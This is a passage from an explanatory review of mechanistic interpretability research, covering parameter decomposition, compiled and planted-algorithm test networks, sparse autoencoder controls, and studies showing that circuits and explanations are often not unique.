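The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the similarity between a subcomponent's reading direction and its closest match in another run averaged 0.52. The average was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, which have to match in both. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and 0.61 respectively when trained in the usual way, and 0.44 and 0.35 when trained on the final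 output. VPD's decomposition is therefore far from identifiable in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of mechanisms, and suggest that many different sets might be equally faithful. If so, a subcomponent from one run is better evidence of a direction the network can use than of a unique part of the network.

### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the 150 subcomponents needed for this prediction and used the adversary to check that the rest could be removed.

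Two pathways contribute most. In the first, subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the word is female to the position of "lost". The subcomponents that determine which positions this attention reads from are active on almost every token, so the model seems to copy from the preceding word routinely. Ablating the subcomponent that writes the result changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second pathway, subcomponents in the third layer's MLP detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

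The researchers repeated the pruning without the adversary and were left with six subcomponents, almost exactly the main ones in these two pathways. On their own, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. But when the adversary could partly switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

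The larger circuit is also incomplete, though much less so. It gave "her" a probability of 1.000 with everything else off and 0.443 under the adversary. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. They argue that many published circuits probably have the same weakness as the small one, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else at once.

A similar analysis of "The prince lost his crown" produced another circuit of six subcomponents. Its first pathway responds to both men and women, but more often to men. When the model ran on the princess sentence with only these six subcomponents, it predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the model's default and that evidence of a female subject overrides it.

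### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent is a separate mechanism, changing it should alter one behaviour and leave the others alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, with "o" instead of ")" after the colon. They could not just change how the model treats colons, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the opening character of an emoticon but very little to the same character elsewhere. They kept the reading direction of one subcomponent, so that it would respond to the same inputs, and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions.

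The researchers compared the manual edit with a LoRA, a small adjustment to the same matrix learned through training. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on the words around the emoticons than the manual edit did, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, the LoRA was better on both. They say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does, but not that editing by hand is better than training. They think manual editing may be useful where labelled examples are scarce or where someone needs to understand the change.

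### The shortest description of what?

Braun and colleagues base parameter decomposition on minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the shortest one. As the squaring machine showed, the shortest account can describe the wrong algorithm. Parameter decomposition is less prone to that mistake because the components have to add up to the network's actual weights. But the weights can be divided in countless ways, and researchers can use the principle to choose among them only after deciding what to describe.

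Sparse autoencoders look for a short description of activations, made up of the active dictionary entries and their strengths, while VPD looks for a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens when subcomponents meet at a nonlinear function. They regard the length of the weights' description as only a stand-in for the length of that description, because a few simple subcomponents could still interact in complicated ways. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

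The difficulty becomes practical when VPD groups subcomponents into full components. The method assigns each grouping a cost and tries to reduce it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions where group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name one group from a list the reader already has. The term $\alpha r_i$ is the length of a description of the group's contents for a reader who has no list and wants to understand only one input.

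Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits. Two subcomponents, each in its own group, are important at 100 positions each and coincide at 50 of them. Describing them separately takes 2 × 100 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α bits. Merging them creates one group that is important at 150 positions and takes about 150 × (10 + 2α) = 1,500 + 300α bits. Merging therefore shortens the description only if α is below 5. The network doesn't determine α, which reflects how much the researcher cares about explaining a single input as opposed to the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they mostly interpreted the subcomponents without grouping them.

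## Testing methods on networks whose algorithm is known

It is hard to tell how much of VPD's decomposition of a language model is correct, because nobody has an independent list of that model's mechanisms. Researchers can create an answer key by choosing an algorithm and building a network that carries it out. They then check whether an interpretability method recovers the algorithm.

*Tracr* presents a compiler of the same name that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. One example calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

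```python
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The selector `prevs` matches each position with itself and all earlier ones. On the input "xacx", the other two variables take these values:

| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It turns element-wise operations into MLPs and each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head, then arranges these parts in layers so that each runs after the parts it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. In this example the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a start marker and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP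 writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer averages it over the selected positions to produce `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers.

### Reading the program back from the weights

One could probably write an exact inverse of Tracr, but Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that it would work only on Tracr's own output. He instead trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as input, to predict the program. Training requires many pairs of weights and programs. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that these pairs have to start from the program because describing trained transformers automatically is the unsolved problem, whereas a computer can generate random programs and compile them.

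Baker also made two harder datasets. In one, a trained matrix compresses the residual stream of each compiled network. In the other, which he calls natural, all the weights start out random and training makes each layer's output match that of the compiled network.

| Weights | Distinct networks | Program tokens predicted correctly | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73% | 0.3–0.4% |
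| Compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60% | 0.0% |

The decline is partly because the meta-models overfitted the smaller datasets. Even on compiled weights, the meta-model often missed operations that Tracr had merged into the same MLP.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better on compiled weights. They trained on about 533,000 pairs with programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new networks, 26% of the predicted programs were identical to the original, 91% compiled, and 73% gave the same outputs. Their model predicts a program one token at a time, using the tokens it has already predicted, while Baker's predicts all the tokens at once. That may explain much of the gap, though the two sets of programs also differed.

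Some of the programs that gave the right outputs differed only trivially from the original. One replaced the absolute value of a count with a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which makes no difference because counts are never negative. But about 60% of a sample of the programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, so some of the 73% may describe a different algorithm from the original. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights look very different from compiled ones, and that their decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it can decompile.

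Meta-models have done better on narrower questions. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of which had backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. The meta-model detected backdoors from the weights with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same kind as in training, and had some success with other kinds. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues have also used meta-models to generate RASP programs.

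### Planting an algorithm in more natural weights

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. A method could therefore find the algorithm by looking for the few nonzero weights, but that would not help with a trained network. Compressing the residual stream creates some superposition, but *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that parts of the network that were entirely zero remain in the compressed version.

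Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer for each program instead. They assign every step of the program to an attention head or MLP. During training, they replace the activations for a step in the compiled network, and those of the matching part of the new one, with activations from a different input (an interchange intervention). They penalise any difference between the two networks' outputs.

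Replacing only the activations of parts that have an assigned step leaves the other parts unchecked. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the network has three parts, one of which is assigned the whole calculation. The other two could add $x$ and subtract $x$, which are steps not in the program. The output would still be right, and replacing the assigned part's activation would still have the expected effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the activations of unassigned parts during training, and penalise the network if its output changes. In the example, replacing the activation of only the part that adds $x$ would give the wrong answer, so training would remove both extra steps.

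InterpBench contains 86 of these models. GPT-4 wrote the RASP programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 came from an existing collection. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for completing sentences with the right name. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

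Gupta and colleagues say, however, that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, because setting activations outside them to zero (zero ablation) has an effect. Replacing those activations with ones from another input or with an average has little or no effect, and they also note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

A test on 16 of the models compared five methods that search for circuits automatically. Each method was scored on how well it separated the connections in the planted circuit from the rest. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. If one score were drawn at random from each of these two methods, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison found no clear difference between them, but it relied mostly on circuits that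 people had worked out by hand.

Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. But the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every intervention test on the validation data. Some of ACDC's advantage may therefore come from how they made the benchmark.

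### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

Planted algorithms can also help test a method that never states an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva make variants of a network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.

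Each round of their test makes two comparisons. One checks whether a variant of network A has activations more similar to those of another variant of A than to those of a variant of network B. The other does the same with A and B exchanged. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is at least as close, over $n$ rounds, the score is

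$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Over 100 rounds, the score is 0 if the variant from the same network is closer in all 200 comparisons, 0.5 if it is closer in 150, and 1 if it is closer in 100. Interchangeable networks would be expected to score 1.

Sun and Toneva built networks that use six known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they made 100 networks with different weights and architectures, using a technique from Gupta and colleagues. Networks with the same algorithm scored high for similarity. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the test also detected broader similarities between algorithms.

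Sun and Toneva then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models use a different one. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the method is right, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Someone still has to find each network's circuit first, to determine which parts the method can safely alter.

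### Sparse autoencoders on features that are known

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers need a list of true features rather than a program. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries to match the data.

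When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its entries. BatchTopK limits the average number of active entries across a batch, while TopK limits the number for each activation. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

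In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. They found almost only the most common ones. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that an autoencoder can miss most of them and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

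The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas features in language are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the features harder to recover, which seems likely given the earlier example of formal legal text.

### Controls with random parts

Even without a list of true features, researchers can test a method by scoring it on a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The autoencoders' dictionary entries were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and other quality scores were broadly similar.

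A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but when it receives real text, it gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can learn an entry for that word. An interpretable entry may therefore describe the text rather than the transformer's algorithm. Entries from a trained transformer may still be meaningful, but their interpretability alone is poor evidence of what the transformer has learned.

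According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the automatic method used to score the entries. The later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, has a narrower title and describes the scores as similar "in many settings".

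Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one control, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a looser control, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction figures are for one design, JumpReLU, and the others are for BatchTopK:

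| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in identifying a concept from one entry | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Interpretability scores, which measure how well a description of an entry predicts which texts activate it, were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the looser control.

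The looser control still allows a lot of learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. The autoencoders with a completely random decoder or encoder did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. Their other half was trained, so their good scores for identifying concepts could partly reflect what that half had learned.

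The controls are therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same distinction, and suggest that new designs should be required to beat these controls by a substantial margin. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the scores in a standard benchmark, partly by checking whether they agreed with the truth on synthetic data. Two of the scores failed several of his tests, and he recommends not using them.

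### From planted algorithms to trained networks

A method's failure to recover a planted algorithm or feature is most informative when the test satisfies the method's assumptions. The artificial activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, yet three of the four designs missed most of the features. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee the right features, even when the method's assumptions hold.

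Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuits in InterpBench's small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The argument is reasonable when a method fails because it can't separate a circuit from the rest of the network. It is less convincing for gradient-based methods, since these models have unusually small gradients and ordinary models may not.

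Success on a network with a planted algorithm is harder to generalize to ordinarily trained networks. Each InterpBench model performs a single task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same parts. A person or GPT-4 wrote the planted algorithms, and training may also produce algorithms that neither would think to write. For modular addition, a person would probably have written a program that adds the numbers and subtracts $P$ when necessary, but training can produce a network that turns the numbers into angles. A method that recovers the planted program perfectly could still be unable to describe what the trained network does.

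Most InterpBench models are built to carry out each step of the algorithm in a single attention head or MLP, so a method that examines these parts one at a time starts with the right units. These would be the wrong units for the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, where a mechanism can span several heads.

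## An XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

Researchers can plant a known algorithm in a network to test whether a method finds it. Méloux and colleagues used small networks to count how many different answers can pass the usual tests.

The main example is a network that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, A and B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. Nobody built a particular algorithm into it, so before analysis, it could be combining simple logic gates in any of several ways.

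### Two strategies and their tests

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A candidate circuit $S$ runs alone, with every other neuron and connection removed, and its circuit error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full model $g$:

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbb{1}[S(x)=g(x)]$$

Here $X$ is the set of test inputs, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Méloux and colleagues call a circuit perfect if its error is zero.

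To interpret the circuit, the researchers label each neuron with a logic gate and choose a boundary between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The labels form a consistent mapping if they agree with the network at every step. For example, if a neuron is labeled "and" and the activations of both neurons feeding it count as 1, its own activation must also count as 1.

The other strategy is to state an algorithm and then look for the neurons that carry it out. The usual test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. An interchange intervention makes this change by copying a value from one run into another.

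Suppose the algorithm computes `either = A or B` and `both = A and B`, then outputs 1 if `either` is 1 and `both` is 0. We can test the hypothesis that a certain neuron holds `both` by running the network on the source input (1, 1) and recording the neuron's activation. We then run the network on the base input (1, 0) with that neuron held at the recorded value. In the algorithm, this changes `both` to 1 and leaves `either` at 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0. If the network's output doesn't change, the hypothesis is wrong.

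Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$ for which the altered algorithm and the altered network give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\left[A_s(b) = N_s(b)\right]$$

With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs. Copying `both` changes the algorithm's output in only 5 of them, so a neuron with no effect would score 11/16, or 69%. Scores well above 50% can therefore mean very little on this task. Méloux and colleagues counted a mapping only if every intermediate variable had an IIA of exactly 1.

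### How many explanations passed

They found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each. If anything, the interpretation count is too low, because the search assigned each gate to a single neuron and ignored gates spread over several.

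Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

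Unfinished training explains little of this. Training to a much lower loss reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Even some random, untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

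A network of fixed size had fewer explanations per gate when it had to compute more gates in parallel, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model has far more to learn than a few logic gates, so there is reason to hope that it has fewer valid explanations for each task. But the decline was statistically significant only up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search in full, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of the 3,209, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

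### Any algorithm, any network

In these experiments, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a particular set of neurons. This is restrictive because networks often spread a feature over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the mapping is more flexible.

The more flexible version first passes a layer's activations $h$ through an invertible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map. The researcher swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, then applies $\varphi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations, and the network continues from there. Researchers usually restrict $\varphi$ to a rotation, which is linear, and train it so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

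Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
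- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the requirement about identifying inputs. The requirement about reachable outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

The theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, which is also why the result is worrying. If each input produces a distinct set of activations, an unrestricted map can use them to look up the input. If every output can also be produced by some set of activations, the inverse map can convert each swapped combination into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Even an XOR network that stored its four answers in a table could therefore be aligned with "either but not both".

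The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it or that it works on new inputs. In experiments with Pythia models, however, Sutter and colleagues found maps that worked on held-out data. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

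The maps failed for one candidate algorithm on a different task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. That algorithm began by copying the first vector, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small in this case.

Requiring a linear map makes the test informative again. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect alignment only by the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. On the vector task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which is a clue about where the network handles the relevant variables. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

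But a linear test would miss any concepts that networks represent nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Requiring linearity also does not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotation in their mappings, a stricter rule than linearity, and 159 mappings still passed.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

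Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a random sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C".

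They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They extracted three circuits for each condition and model, 75 in all. They found the circuits with ACDC, which tests each connection by replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt.

The circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. But two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

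To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

They also ran interchange interventions on the complete models, without using the extracted circuits. They copied the activations at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence about how the answer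 gets to the final position.

Makou and colleagues used a control experiment to show that their tests can detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the network, and adding connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. They also repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, where circuits again differed in structure but worked across bands.

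### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about GPT-2 small and the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. To test whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about a model, he varied the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts, using only options from published software.

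This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short standard statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the part of the model where most of it lies. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

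Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still high for a question as basic as whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers. But circuits of the same size agreed with one another more than random sets of connections did, so they contain some information about the model.

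Mahale tested whether all these circuits are interchangeable by comparing which examples each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of the examples, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracy alone would produce, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. He concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### Why the two studies disagree

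The studies compare very different sets of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one threshold per model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. Mahale's set includes many circuits that barely work. A third of them contain only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the circuit size with the lowest average accuracy scored about 51%, close to chance for a choice between the two names. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will get different examples right, whatever mechanism the model uses.

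That can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where circuits were about 95% accurate. But at that accuracy, kappa depends on whether the few remaining mistakes fall on the same examples. Two circuits could both contain the main mechanism and make different mistakes because each is missing different minor parts.

The results of Makou and colleagues may look much the same on this measure. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. The circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples from their own band, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, and that claim depends on the other tests.

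Mahale did not check whether adding connections from one circuit improves another, nor did he swap activations within the full model. His results are strong evidence that a single extracted circuit does not reliably show where a behaviour happens, at least for this model and task, but weak evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for it. Makou and colleagues provide better evidence of a common mechanism, but for simpler tasks and only one kind of variation.

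### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* comes closest to a full enumeration in a language model. It tests all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons that researchers might report as a group, but doesn't cover the whole network.

One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, the model has to identify Simba as an intermediate step. The experiment copied the activations of the 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into this one, to see whether the model would then prefer "Simba". Across similar questions and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed it.

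The full group was seldom necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. According to the paper, the dividing line between weak and strong was chosen after some of the results had been examined.

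Two subsets that share no neurons are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse it, so many pairs of subsets share no neurons. If it starts at 4, with the same effect per neuron, a reversal takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The real effects were close to additive in this way. In a typical case, the sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, so much of the apparent multiplicity probably comes from counting the different sets of neurons that can cross the same threshold.

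### How the choice of ablation changes the result

In a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the same paper found that setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model evidently needs this roughly constant signal, but the signal does not determine which city it names. A researcher who only set the neurons to zero might have concluded that they store facts about Paris.

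Makou and colleagues found a similar problem. With their usual ablation, band-specific connections helped slightly more on their own band than on others. The difference was only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points but was statistically significant in every model. It was no longer significant when they replaced signals with their average, and it nearly vanished when they set the signals to zero. They take this as a sign that the advantage came from the ablation method. However, zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

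The result depends even more on which connections the test leaves switched on. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised the measured accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit can seem almost fully faithful.

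Mahale's results suggest that agreeing on one standard method would not be enough to end the disagreement. Ablation type and corrupted prompt together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, yet fixing the ablation type reduced disagreement between statements only from 73% to 70%. Fixing the score had the largest effect, reducing it to 59%. He also cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores can change greatly with seemingly insignificant details of the test.

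### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The XOR network is a favourable case for the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to support prediction or control. All 85 perfect circuits give the right output for all four inputs, and each of the 159 mappings correctly predicts the interchange interventions it describes. Someone who only wants to change the network's output can use any of them.

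This view works less well when people need to know where or how something happens. If one analyst reports that a behaviour depends on the early layers and another reports that it depends on the late layers, an auditor can't use both reports. Mahale proposes counting a statement as reliable only if it holds across most reasonable choices of method. At his most lenient setting, 80% of the circuits would have to support the same statement, but only 41% supported the most common one.

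Another response is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest also requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and include a justification for anything it leaves out. Parameter decomposition's adversarial ablations are one test of this kind.

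A second XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, shows how far stricter criteria could go. It had 114,230 consistent interpretations. When they tested 56 possible formulas with interchange interventions, only four passed, with 12 mappings between them. The two searches allowed different gates, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the intervention test was clearly much harder to pass. Two of the four formulas were

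$$(A \lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B), \qquad \lnot\big((A\land B)\lor\lnot(A\lor B)\big)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The left formula is "at least one, and not both", and the right one is "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high activation stands for a statement or its opposite. They are arguably one explanation under two names.

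The other two formulas are also equivalent to each other in this way. They add a redundant step that checks again whether at least one input is 1. Merging the equivalent pairs leaves six mappings, two for the short algorithm and four for the longer one.

Minimality favours the short algorithm, since the longer one's extra check never changes the answer. But the longer algorithm uses all three neurons in the first hidden layer and the short one uses only two, so completeness favours the longer one. Stricter criteria reduce thousands of explanations to a handful here, but the choice among those depends on which criterion matters more.

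It is also possible that the rival explanations describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. The same network supports this for some of them. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. Half of these label a certain neuron "not both", and the other half label it "neither". The boundaries they report for the two labels imply that its activation has three levels:

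| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation | Boundary at −0.003 ("not both") | Boundary at 0.321 ("neither") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron responds differently to zero, one and two active inputs. The labels conflict only because the search allows two values, so it has to merge the middle level with the one above or below. With three values, the neuron could be described as counting its active inputs, and the labels would no longer conflict.

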